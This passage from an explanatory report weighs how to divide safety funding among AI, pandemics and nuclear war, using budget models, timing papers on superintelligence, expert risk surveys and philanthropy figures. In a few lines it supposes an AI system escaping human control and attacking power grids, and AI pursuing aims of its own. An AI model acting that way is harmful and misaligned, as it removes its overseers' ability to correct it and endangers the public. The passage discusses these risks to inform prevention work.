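| Lives saved by the next $1 million, before the grants | 13.3 | 20 | 20 |
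| Best total spending | $400 million | $300 million | $100 million |
| Best new grant | $100 million | $150 million | $50 million |
| Lives saved by the next $1 million, after the grants | 10 | 10 | 10 |

AI has the largest value of a and ends up with the most money in total, but pandemics get the largest new grant because other funders had neglected them more. The first $100 million should all go to pandemics and nuclear war, because until then an extra dollar does more good there than it would on AI. A fund smaller than that would therefore give AI nothing.

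The best split would save about 3,920 lives, compared with about 3,780 if each threat received $100 million and only about 2,770 if everything went to AI. So a fund loses little by getting the proportions somewhat wrong, but a lot by putting all of a large budget into a well-funded field. These results assume that returns vary smoothly with spending. If a project achieves nothing below some minimum size, the fund has to compare whole projects.

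### Uncertain returns and other funders

Nobody knows the value of a for any of these threats. Suppose the fund thinks AI's a is equally likely to be 1 or 7. The average is still 4, and since the good done is proportional to a, a fund maximizing expected lives saved should keep the same split. Uncertainty changes the split only when it changes the average. If AI's a is equally likely to be 4 or 12, the average is 8 and the best grant to AI rises to $233 million. If the average is 2.4 or less, AI should get nothing.

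The fund can also pay for evidence. If it could learn whether AI's a was 1 or 7 before dividing the budget, it would give AI either nothing or $209 million, and would save about 510 more lives on average. It could spend about $45 million on learning this and still break even.

Other funders may respond to the grants by withdrawing or adding money. If they withdraw 25 cents from AI for every dollar the fund gives, and spend it on something unrelated to safety, each dollar adds only 75 cents, and the best grant to AI falls from $100 million to $50 million. If they withdraw 40 cents, the best grant falls to zero. If a government instead adds 50 cents to every dollar the fund gives for AI, the best grant rises to $150 million.

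The withdrawn money might go to one of the other threats instead. Suppose all the other funders agree about a, follow the same rule and can move their money freely. If the fund gives its whole $300 million to AI, they will take $200 million out of AI and put $150 million into pandemics and $50 million into nuclear war. The totals are the same as before, so the fund's choice makes no difference. Few real funders are this flexible. A health agency, for example, usually can't start paying for arms control talks. A fund therefore needs to know which donors would react, and what they would have done without its grant.

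### Defences that cover two threats

These calculations treat the threats as separate, but AI may make a pandemic more likely. In *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) argues that this makes pandemic preparation more valuable. He compares an AI model to a tutor who helps with each problem as it comes up, which is far more useful than a manual to someone working with a virus. He cites a report from the AI company Anthropic on five cases of researchers using its models in ways that "could support biological weapons development". Tabarrok admits that nobody knows whether these researchers meant to build weapons, or how common such use is. The cases make the danger more believable, but they don't show how much AI adds to it.

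AI can also speed up vaccine discovery, but he doubts that institutions will deploy the vaccines as fast. He therefore favours measures governments can prepare in advance, such as waste-water monitoring, libraries of ready-made vaccine designs, plans for trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and an emergency trust fund.

If he is right, the fund should raise its value of a for pandemics. If that value rises from 3 to 4, the best grant for pandemics rises from $150 million to $206 million, and the best grant for AI falls from $100 million to $56 million. So a fund may respond to a greater danger from AI by giving less to work on AI itself. It can't move all the money to pandemics, though, because vaccines would be useless against an AI system that escaped human control and attacked power grids.

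When a defence protects against two threats, a funder should count both benefits. Suppose a fund is considering a wastewater monitoring network that costs $10 million. In expectation, the network would save 60 people from natural and accidental outbreaks and 50 from outbreaks caused deliberately or otherwise by people with AI's help. The last $10 million of the fund's other spending saves about 100. A pandemic team that counted only the 60 would reject the network, and so would an AI team that counted only the 50. But the network would save 110 in total, so the fund should pay for it.

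The opposite mistake is to count the same people twice. If the pandemic team includes every outbreak, its figure of 110 already includes the AI team's 50, and adding the two would give a false total of 160. An analyst can prevent this by listing each possible outbreak under exactly one cause, adding up the lives saved, and counting the cost once. How the two teams share the bill doesn't affect whether the network is worth buying.

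The credit also depends on what else the fund buys. If safeguards on AI models would already stop half of the AI-assisted outbreaks, the network would save only 25 people from those outbreaks and 85 in all, and would no longer be worth its cost. So the analyst should compare the network alone, the safeguards alone and both together, instead of adding two separate estimates.

A more sweeping argument about how risks interact implies that nearly all the money should go to AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the view that other problems can wait for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts. On this view, the other problems won't matter if superintelligence is hostile, and it can solve them if it is aligned with human aims. Drug research done without AI, for example, has little lasting value if AI will soon make it much faster. But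 this view applies only to problems that arise after superintelligence does, and a nuclear war or an outbreak that someone causes with an earlier model could come first.

### Whether delaying advanced AI lowers total risk

An aligned superintelligence might remove other dangers, which is also an argument against delaying it. Delay gives safety researchers more time, but it leaves people exposed to those dangers for longer.

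According to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), delaying superintelligence by a year lowers total existential risk if that year's safety work cuts the risk from AI by more than the other risks rise. The paper's guess is that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research removes about one percentage point. Using Toby Ord's estimates, it puts the combined yearly risk from natural disasters, nuclear war, climate change and similar dangers at about 0.003%, so the benefit of delay easily exceeds the added risk from these sources.

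New technologies such as engineered viruses are a stronger reason to hurry. Ord estimates their combined risk this century at about 8%, close to his 10% for AI. But spread evenly over the century, that is less than 0.1 percentage points a year, far below the one point that a year of safety work is supposed to gain. On the paper's numbers, then, delay would be a mistake only if the danger from these technologies were concentrated in a few years.

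Comparing percentage points also makes delay look slightly worse than it is. Binder's model from the previous year, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), handles this more exactly. The chance of a good outcome is the chance that nothing else destroys humanity before the launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch is safe. Delay therefore helps as long as

yearly gain in the chance of a safe launch ÷ present chance of a safe launch > yearly risk of extinction from other causes

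With a 50% chance of a safe launch and a gain of one point a year, the left side is 2%. Suppose a three-year delay raises the chance of a safe launch from 50% to 53%, but exposes humanity to a new technology with a one-in-30 chance of causing extinction. The chance of surviving both is 29/30 × 53%, or 51.2%, so the delay still helps. It does so even though the new danger is 3.3 points and the safety work removes only three, because the new technology lowers the chance of success only in cases where the launch would have been safe.

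Binder also considers how much risk to accept at launch. If the risk from AI falls by 10% a year and other causes of extinction amount to 0.1% a year, humanity should wait until the AI risk is about 1%. A government that fears for its own survival has a reason to launch sooner. If it put its yearly chance of destruction at 1%, it would launch at an AI risk of about 9% under the same formula. Safety research could then backfire, because a technique that cut the risk from 12% to 8% would prompt this government to launch when humanity as a whole would do better to wait.

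Later work is often less favourable to delay. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, find that if risky technology already exists, the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. The 2024 version of the paper gives two reasons. Faster growth shortens the time people spend at each dangerous stage, and richer societies will pay more for safety, as in Aschenbrenner's earlier model. But this result is about speeding up all technology together. A funder who can advance safety research while capability stands still has a better option than speeding up or delaying all technology.

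*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models a version of that option, in which a company puts all its computing power into safety first and then develops its models at the usual pace. The wait sets development back less than one might expect because computing power quadruples each year in the model's main scenario. A company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computers to match the research it would have done with half of them a year earlier, so much of the remainder can go to safety. In one case, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years' service. The model assumes that safety knowledge from weaker systems still protects people from stronger ones.

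In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers how delay would affect people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence might cure ageing and most diseases. If it raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it immediately would lengthen the average life even if the risk of killing everyone were as high as 97%. If it added only 20 years, that risk could be no higher than 33%. In his models, when waiting makes AI safer, the best delay is usually a few years at most, and it is often best to advance quickly to the final stage and then pause briefly. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls this a case for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

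Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. But such a patient normally decides for himself, while an AI company would impose the risk on everybody, including people who would rather keep their remaining 40 years. Enforced delay would also harm people whom the AI would have cured. The paper leaves out future generations, so its analysis doesn't settle the question about total existential risk in the 2022 paper. Someone who counts future people would accept many more deaths from disease to lower the chance of extinction.

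### Taking computing power from customers or from research

Slowing AI down also frees computing power for safety research. Gan applies the rule of equal marginal returns to an AI company's computing power. In the baseline, half of it goes to building stronger models, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. A regulator limits how much service customers may lose over an 18-month period of rapid progress, and wants the largest cut in risk for that loss.

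Taking computing power from capability research, the work on stronger models, gives safety researchers more time before each advance. But it also prolongs the danger from existing models and makes customers wait longer for the computers that the research will free when it finishes. In the baseline, a unit of computing power moved to safety removes 25% more risk if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers. But if all the freed computers could serve customers, the delay outweighs this advantage. Taking from customers then removes 0.084 units of risk per unit of lost service, compared with 0.062 for taking from research. If none of the freed computers could serve customers, the figure for research rises to 0.111, which makes it the better source. Gan measures risk by adding up the monthly chances of catastrophe, so a 75% chance is about 1.39 units.

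At the baseline limit on lost service, the timing of safety work matters more than whether its computing power comes from customer service or capability research. If the company devotes a constant share of about 15% of its computing power to safety, taken from customer service, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 58%. For the same loss of service, the company can lower it to 51% by starting with more than a third of its computing power in safety and reducing the share later. Cutting capability research as well would lower it by less than one more percentage point. Starting with a high share helps because safety knowledge gained early protects people for the whole period, and customers give up less when computers are few and models are weak.

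The choice of source is sensitive to several assumptions:

- If capability research uses more than 64% of the computing power instead of half, it should pay whatever customers could do with the released computers. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 put at least 73% of its spending on computing outside paying customers, though this includes free users and internal work.
- If customers value extra service much less once they have plenty, the remaining service is precious to them and research should pay. If its value falls only slowly, customers should.
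- If safety research is less than about 14% as productive as Gan assumes, customers should pay even when they could never use the released computers, because slower progress mostly prolongs the danger.

The starting level of risk does not change which source of computing power is better. Gan takes the 75% chance of catastrophe from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, but the same source is better at 25%. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is could therefore agree on who should give up computing power, though they would still need to agree on how fast safety research reduces the risk. Gan derives that rate from the group's judgment that the risk would be 40% if developers had to make a documented case that their systems were safe. The assumption that a 12-month pause would lower the risk to the same level is Gan's own.

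### One best option or several

A small donor who wants to save the most lives in expectation has no reason to diversify. Suppose she has $1 million, and a is 1.1 for nuclear war instead of 1. Her money would save 22 people through work on nuclear war, 20 through work on pandemics, or 13 through AI safety. Spreading it would make it less likely that all of her projects fail, but would save fewer people on average. The $300 million fund should diversify because its own grants use up the best opportunities.

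Moral uncertainty can be another reason to spread the money. Suppose a fund gives equal credence to two views. On the first, only people alive now matter, and AI's a is 2. On the second, future generations matter too, and AI's a is 8. The values for pandemics and nuclear war stay the same. If the views share a common scale, the fund can use the average of 5 and give AI $144 million. Or it can treat the views as groups in a parliament, each controlling half the money. The group that cares only about present people will then spend its $150 million on pandemics and nuclear war, and the other group will spend its half on AI.

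The two methods give very different results when far more is at stake under one view than under the other. If AI's a is eight million under the second view, the average is about four million and AI gets the whole $300 million, even though the fund gives that view only an even chance of being right. In the parliament, AI still gets $150 million. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one participant defends the paper's focus on existing people as possibly one "caucus" in such a parliament. But a parliament can waste money. If one group paid to bring superintelligence forward and the other paid to delay it, their efforts would largely cancel out, and both might do better to agree on funding safety research.

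Under deep uncertainty, a funder can't put credible probabilities on the possibilities. Suppose the fund knows that AI's a is either 1 or 7 but doesn't know which is more likely. It could choose the split with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the number of additional lives it would have saved had it known the true value. Giving AI nothing risks a regret of about 1,500 lives, and giving it $209 million risks about 1,600. Giving it $87 million leads to a regret of about 510 lives whichever value is true. This method favours diversification, though the split depends heavily on which possibilities the fund includes.

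Planning for the worst case is less reliable, because the result depends on how the fund defines the worst case. If it is the case in which the grants save the fewest lives, the fund should assume that a is 1 and give AI nothing. If it is the case in which the most people die despite the grants, and a might be 7 because AI is far more dangerous, the fund should assume that a is 7 and give AI $209 million.

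Gan uses the regret method for a regulator who must fix how the company divides its computing power before knowing which of 13 possibilities describes how safety research works. At the baseline limit on lost service, not knowing adds at most 0.15 percentage points of risk in the ten possibilities where safety research doesn't also make models more capable. Where it does, not knowing adds up to 5.9 points, because the regulator could have chosen more safety research within that limit. So finding out whether safety work speeds up development may be more useful than measuring how productive it is. A small regret doesn't make the rule safe, though, because the chance of catastrophe is still above 99% if the danger continues after the 18-month period.

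*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* recommends actions that are likely to help in a wide range of scenarios, including safety research, work on other existential risks and better international relations. Safety research is less certain to help if Binder is right that it can encourage a frightened government to launch AI too soon. Reducing the chance of nuclear war instead encourages the government to wait. If it cut the government's yearly chance of destruction from 1% to 0.5%, the highest AI risk at which the government would launch would fall from about 9% to 5%.

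## Expert rankings and public surveys of catastrophic risks

The models for dividing a budget need a probability for each danger. There has never been an AI takeover or a war that ended civilisation, so these probabilities can't be calculated from past cases. Researchers instead ask people for estimates, and the answers depend heavily on who is asked and what counts as a catastrophe.

### A Delphi study of AI risks

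Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to compare 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed them all. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. The researchers recruited people from a list they had compiled, through participants' referrals and professional networks, and by accepting volunteers. Of the 826 people they invited from the list or by referral, 163 completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who worry about AI may be more likely to volunteer. Participants also rated only the risks they knew about, so as few as 34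 people rated some of them.

For each risk, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or harm to something like democracy on a similar scale. The financial threshold is low enough that a disaster would count even if nobody died, provided it did a hundredth of the economic damage of COVID-19, which 80,000 Hours puts at over $10 trillion.

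On the assumption that governments and companies carry on as they are, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. These five had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe | Chance with pragmatic mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities: AI able to cause mass harm, whether through misuse, accident or aims of its own | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
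| Competitive dynamics: a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks: people deliberately using AI to attack | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation: AI concentrating wealth and control in a few hands | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The order within this group means very little. The averages differ by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the 95% confidence interval for power centralisation, 12.1% to 24.8%, includes the central estimates for the others. The rankings also depend on the wording of the question. When Saeri and colleagues asked everyone to name their three greatest concerns, the most common answer was weapons and cyberattacks, chosen by only 26.8%. Excessive reliance on AI ranked eighth on that question but twentieth by severity.

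Adding the risks together would be a mistake because the categories overlap. An AI system that helped somebody make a biological weapon, for example, could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%, but that calculation doesn't work for overlapping categories. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for a combined probability, and the answers, taken at face value, show only that it is at least 21.5%.

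### What the panel expected mitigation to change

The panel also judged a scenario in which governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Average severity fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 points for all 24 risks. The chance of a catastrophe fell by about ten percentage points for both dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics. It stayed above 10% for five risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). It did not fall below 5% for any risk.

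These reductions are hard to interpret because Saeri and colleagues deliberately described the efforts only briefly. One expert may have imagined a licensing law and another a few voluntary tests. The largest risks also had the most room to fall, so a ten-point drop doesn't show that a risk is especially easy to reduce.

The panel put most of the responsibility for addressing the risks on governments and the developers of general-purpose AI, and judged users and the wider public the most vulnerable. These ratings don't settle who should bear the cost of safety rules, because participants gave a single rating for an actor's obligation to act, its ability to act and its part in causing the harm. A high score for developers could mean that they are to blame, or only that they are in the best position to help.

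The study ranks dangers within AI, so a funder deciding whether to prioritize AI over nuclear war or pandemics needs a survey that covers all three.

### Forecasts that compare AI, pandemics and nuclear war

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made that comparison in 2022. Its 169 participants were either domain experts, who study subjects such as AI or disease, or superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They forecast individually, then debated their forecasts online. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

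The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports the tournament's main results. The median domain expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Saeri and colleagues point out that a catastrophe in the tournament meant about 800 million deaths, compared with one million in their own study. They give this as one reason why forecasting tournaments produced estimates of 0.01–0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, while their panel gave some AI risks more than 20%.

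In the comments under the announcement, readers set the superforecasters' medians beside the estimates in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*:

| | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe, 2021–2120 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.1% |

Ord's figures should be somewhat higher than the superforecasters', since existential catastrophe covers more than extinction. But that can hardly explain why his figure for pandemics is more than 300 times theirs when the two nearly agree about nuclear war. Ord thinks an engineered pandemic is 33 times as likely as nuclear war to destroy humanity's future, while the superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered pandemic to cause extinction. A fund that ranked threats by these probabilities would put AI first either way, but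 its second choice would depend on whose figures it used.

Domain experts put the chance of extinction at about 3% for AI and 0.55% for nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that, in percentage points, experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. But the ratios were similar, with the experts' extinction estimate about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and seven times for nuclear war. Both groups therefore thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Their disagreement matters more to a government deciding how much to spend on extinction risks in total than to a fund dividing money between these two.

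The level of all these estimates is doubtful for several reasons. About 42% of the experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may not be typical of their fields. The form of the question can also affect the answers. In a related survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. An error that large is the difference between valuing a programme at $1 billion and valuing it at $1,000. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the effect was probably weaker among tournament participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities.

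Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, even with incentives to share their best arguments. Some participants blamed the format, in which they wrote comments to mostly anonymous teammates and might wait more than a week for a reply.

### How the short-run forecasts have fared

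By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that both superforecasters and domain experts underestimated progress in AI. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and domain experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, including that one, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%.

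The experts' 3% for extinction from AI isn't necessarily the better estimate, because they did worse than superforecasters on some other questions. For example, the experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule of predicting no change. That rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

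The institute also found no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so the results don't show whose extinction estimates to trust. They may still give some participants reason to revise their own. A superforecaster who gave AI a low risk because she expected slow progress should now raise her estimate, but there is much less reason to do so if she expected fast progress and thought people would keep control of the systems. More of the questions will have answers in 2030.

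### Rankings that use more than probability

80,000 Hours currently ranks three problems as the most pressing, nearly tied: loss of control of advanced AI, the use of AI to concentrate power, and engineered pandemics. It ranks great power conflict, factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health and climate change below them. It also thinks the right person could do even more good by pioneering work on a newer problem, such as the moral status of digital minds.

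Probability explains only part of this order. 80,000 Hours thinks a pandemic that kills over 100 million people in the next century is about as likely as a large-scale nuclear war. It gives pandemics priority because an engineered one could kill over 90% of the population and because prevention gets far less attention. Neglect also helps explain where AI-enabled concentration of power ranks. Only tens of people work directly on it, compared with about 1,000 on AI alignment and control.

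80,000 Hours offers its ranking as career advice, and tells readers to prefer an outstanding opportunity on a lower-ranked problem to a mediocre one on a top-ranked problem. Donors should treat the ranking the same way, since a problem's high rank doesn't make every project on it good. The list has also changed a great deal since 2009, when the organisation's founders focused on global poverty. They later turned to factory farming and then to existential risks. 80,000 Hours suggests that work on AI could plausibly do 100 times as much good as the best work in global health, because the problem is so large and neglected, but concedes that progress is much harder to measure in AI.

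The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November by a programme with co-leads in Beijing and Cambridge, sorts AI risks by urgency and potential consequences. A risk is more urgent if it is already doing harm, if the harm spreads quickly, or if there is little time to intervene. Its consequences are greater if they reach more people, last longer or are harder to reverse. Each combination calls for a different response:

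| | Limited consequences | Widespread consequences |
|---|---|---|
| More urgent | Contain the harm quickly | Test systems before release and keep the means to shut them down |
| Less urgent | Manage routinely and review from time to time | Monitor for the long term and adjust in good time |

A wave of voice-cloning fraud would belong in the top left, and gradual damage to employment or education in the bottom right. Advances that could lead to superintelligence need safeguards before release.

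Unlike a rule of pure urgency, this scheme leaves room for prevention, but where it places a new danger can be arbitrary. Loss of control over AI has caused few recorded harms, which makes it less urgent, but it might leave very little time to intervene, which makes it more urgent. The conference sets no numerical thresholds, gives no weights for combining these considerations, and leaves military AI out of the report. The scheme also doesn't compare the costs of responses or account for whom they would harm. Two governments could agree that a system needs testing before release, but one might rely on a voluntary agreement while the other threatens its developers with prison.

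### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI and the falling sky* that predictions of extinction make headlines, so people give them too much weight and neglect immediate problems such as the unfair distribution of AI's benefits and risks. They point out that many of the warnings come from technology leaders, who have a conflict of interest when they lead the debate on AI's ethics because their companies profit from it. Jecker and colleagues also want AI compared with other existential risks, such as those from drug-resistant microbes. They would still take extinction seriously alongside the other concerns.

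Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk from AI make people less worried about its present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 American and British participants, most of them American. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. A second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in a single style so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

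The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms rose by 0.18 points. The second experiment gave the critics some support, because ratings of how much immediate harms would matter fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed the usual standard of significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple comparisons. It didn't recur in the larger third experiment, where participants in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

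This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. The LessWrong essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, saying the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich news release, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The experiments measured people's views after they read five headlines, and years of coverage may have a different effect. The rating scales also let participants raise their concern about everything at once, whereas a fixed budget doesn't allow more spending on everything.

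Critics often worry that governments, as well as the public, will be distracted. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. A survey of the public can't test whether policymakers are distracted. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, similarly notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

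Suppose an official has £10 million for AI policy and spends £6 million of it on checking welfare software for bias. After an international summit on extinction, she moves £3 million from those checks to research on catastrophic risks, although she is as worried about bias as before. A survey of her concerns would show no distraction, but the work on bias would have lost half its money. In another country, the same summit might lead parliament to fund the research with an extra £3 million from general taxation, and the work on bias would lose nothing. Only budget records can show which of these happened. If the money did move, critics would still have to show that it did more good when spent on bias.

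### Whether the public would accept costly or coercive measures

Public concern can help governments pass safety laws, but warnings of extinction may be a poor way to create it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centred on existential risk haven't produced lasting public engagement, and that concern about AI rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, people who want stricter rules against catastrophe have a practical reason to also talk about present harms.

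Even people who are very worried about a risk may not accept a particular measure to reduce it. Someone can be afraid of engineered viruses and still object to inspectors searching her laboratory. In their second experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked about support for AI governance, but a respondent can favour governance in general without accepting higher taxes or a prison sentence for breaking the rules.

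A survey could measure acceptance better by asking people to choose between measures with stated costs. Suppose respondents choose between a voluntary safety scheme that averts 800 deaths and a compulsory licence that costs the same. If they are evenly divided when the licence averts 830 deaths, the typical respondent thinks avoiding that compulsion is worth 30 lives. The researchers could then replace the licence with searches of private homes and see how far the figure rises above 30.

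The researchers would also have to say who bears the burden. People may approve of a quarantine in another city, so the researchers should tell half the respondents that the quarantine would cover their own street. A large gap in support between the two halves would suggest that many supporters expect to be exempt.

### From the chance of disaster to the value of a dollar

These probabilities don't measure how much risk the next dollar would remove. Both groups in the 2022 tournament rated AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. But if $100 million would remove 1% of the nuclear risk and only 0.1% of the AI risk, spending it on nuclear work would reduce extinction risk by nearly twice as much, whichever group's probabilities are right. AI should get the money only if a dollar would remove at least a fifth as large a share of AI risk as it would of nuclear risk.

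Surveys of danger don't measure how much a programme would reduce the risk. Saeri and colleagues say they didn't ask which measures would work, what they would cost or what side effects they might have, and they suggest a separate Delphi study of how effective and tractable the possible measures are. To help set a budget, the researchers running that study would have to describe each programme and its cost, and ask the experts how likely a catastrophe would be with and without the programme.

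## Where safety money has gone

According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, donors gave around $9 million to AI safety in 2017. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave over $400 million in 2025 and plans to give over $1 billion in 2026. 80,000 Hours' best guess is that all philanthropy for AI safety up to mid-2026 came to less than $5 billion. Coefficient is 80,000 Hours' main funder, which is more of a reason to be wary of the article's call for readers to become grantmakers than to doubt these figures.

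Biosecurity gets much less from the same funder. Coefficient's biosecurity team said in a message in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428* that it expected to direct more than $100 million in 2026. The newsletter ChinaTalk puts Western philanthropy for AI safety at $250–600 million a year. That is too low for 2026 if Coefficient carries out its plan for AI safety, so the estimate probably fits an earlier year.

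| Danger | Amount | Period | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Over $400 million | 2025 | Coefficient's grants |
| AI | Over $1 billion | 2026 | Coefficient's planned grants |
| AI | $250–600 million | Per year | Western philanthropy |
| AI | Under $5 billion | All years to mid-2026 | Philanthropy |
| Pandemics | Over $100 million | 2026 | Coefficient's expected grants |
| Pandemics | $1 billion | Per year | Philanthropy for prevention |
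| Worst pandemics | Probably under $10 billion | Per year | All spending on prevention, public and private |
| Nuclear war | $5.44 million | One funding round | Twelve grants from one pooled fund |

The two broad pandemic totals are estimates from 80,000 Hours' ranking of problems. The nuclear figure covers only the first round of grants from a group that Founders Pledge helped found, so it is a poor guide to spending across the whole nuclear field. Adding government money would also require deciding what counts as safety. For example, a defence ministry may regard new missiles as protection against nuclear war, while a disarmament campaigner regards them as part of the danger.

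Coefficient plans to spend roughly ten times as much on AI as on biosecurity in 2026. Governments already pay for much of the work on pandemics, so this difference doesn't show that Coefficient thinks AI is ten times as dangerous.

### How two large funders choose

Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, provide most of Coefficient's money. They choose causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability. For global health, Coefficient also estimates the benefit of each grant. Forbes India reported that every dollar had to do as much good as giving $2,000 to an American who earns $50,000 a year.

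AI safety grantmakers rely less on calculation than malaria grantmakers do. According to 80,000 Hours, they use a mixture of personal rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants. They may calculate the chance that a bill gets through Congress, but they seldom calculate how many lives a grant will save. So when Coefficient divides its money between malaria and AI, it has a fairly exact estimate for malaria but relies mostly on judgment for AI.

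AI's share of the total depends on the period. Forbes India reports that global health has received the largest share of the couple's giving so far, and puts their donations at more than $4 billion in all and more than $600 million in the 2025 financial year. Dividing the $400 million for AI by that $600 million would not give AI's share, because Coefficient also directs other donors' money and the two years may not match. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that in 2026 Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to $1 billion. AI therefore accounts for a little under half of the planned spending on AI, GiveWell and biosecurity combined, and a smaller share once animal welfare and other causes are included.

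The Survival and Flourishing Fund, associated with the investor Jaan Tallinn, uses outside recommenders to assess applications. Its recent rounds have focused on AI, including technical safety and policy. In 2026 it added smaller tracks for animal welfare, climate change and human self-enhancement, so AI presumably still gets most of its money.

In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, the blogger Zvi (2025) describes three rounds as a recommender for a fund. He struggled to find worthy applications in 2021, found plenty in 2024, and in 2025 saw many good organisations outgrowing what the fund could support. He worked well beyond the required hours but still couldn't seriously investigate every promising application.

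When several funders like the same project, each has a reason to let the others pay first, because that leaves it more money for other things. Lightcone Commons, a grantmaking platform, addresses this by splitting a project's cost among interested funders in proportion to the total each is giving in that round. If one funder is giving $3 million and another $1 million, and both want to fund a $400,000 project, they pay $300,000 and $100,000. The platform's developers helped build earlier software that the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants used to distribute over $100 million.

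### The expected money from AI companies

The AI company Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three sources of charitable money from the company:

- Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $74 billion on 23 November.
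- Employees have pledged shares worth about $23 billion, and Anthropic's matching contributions would add roughly $53 billion, both at $95 a share.
- The seven founders have promised 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company's own filing calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

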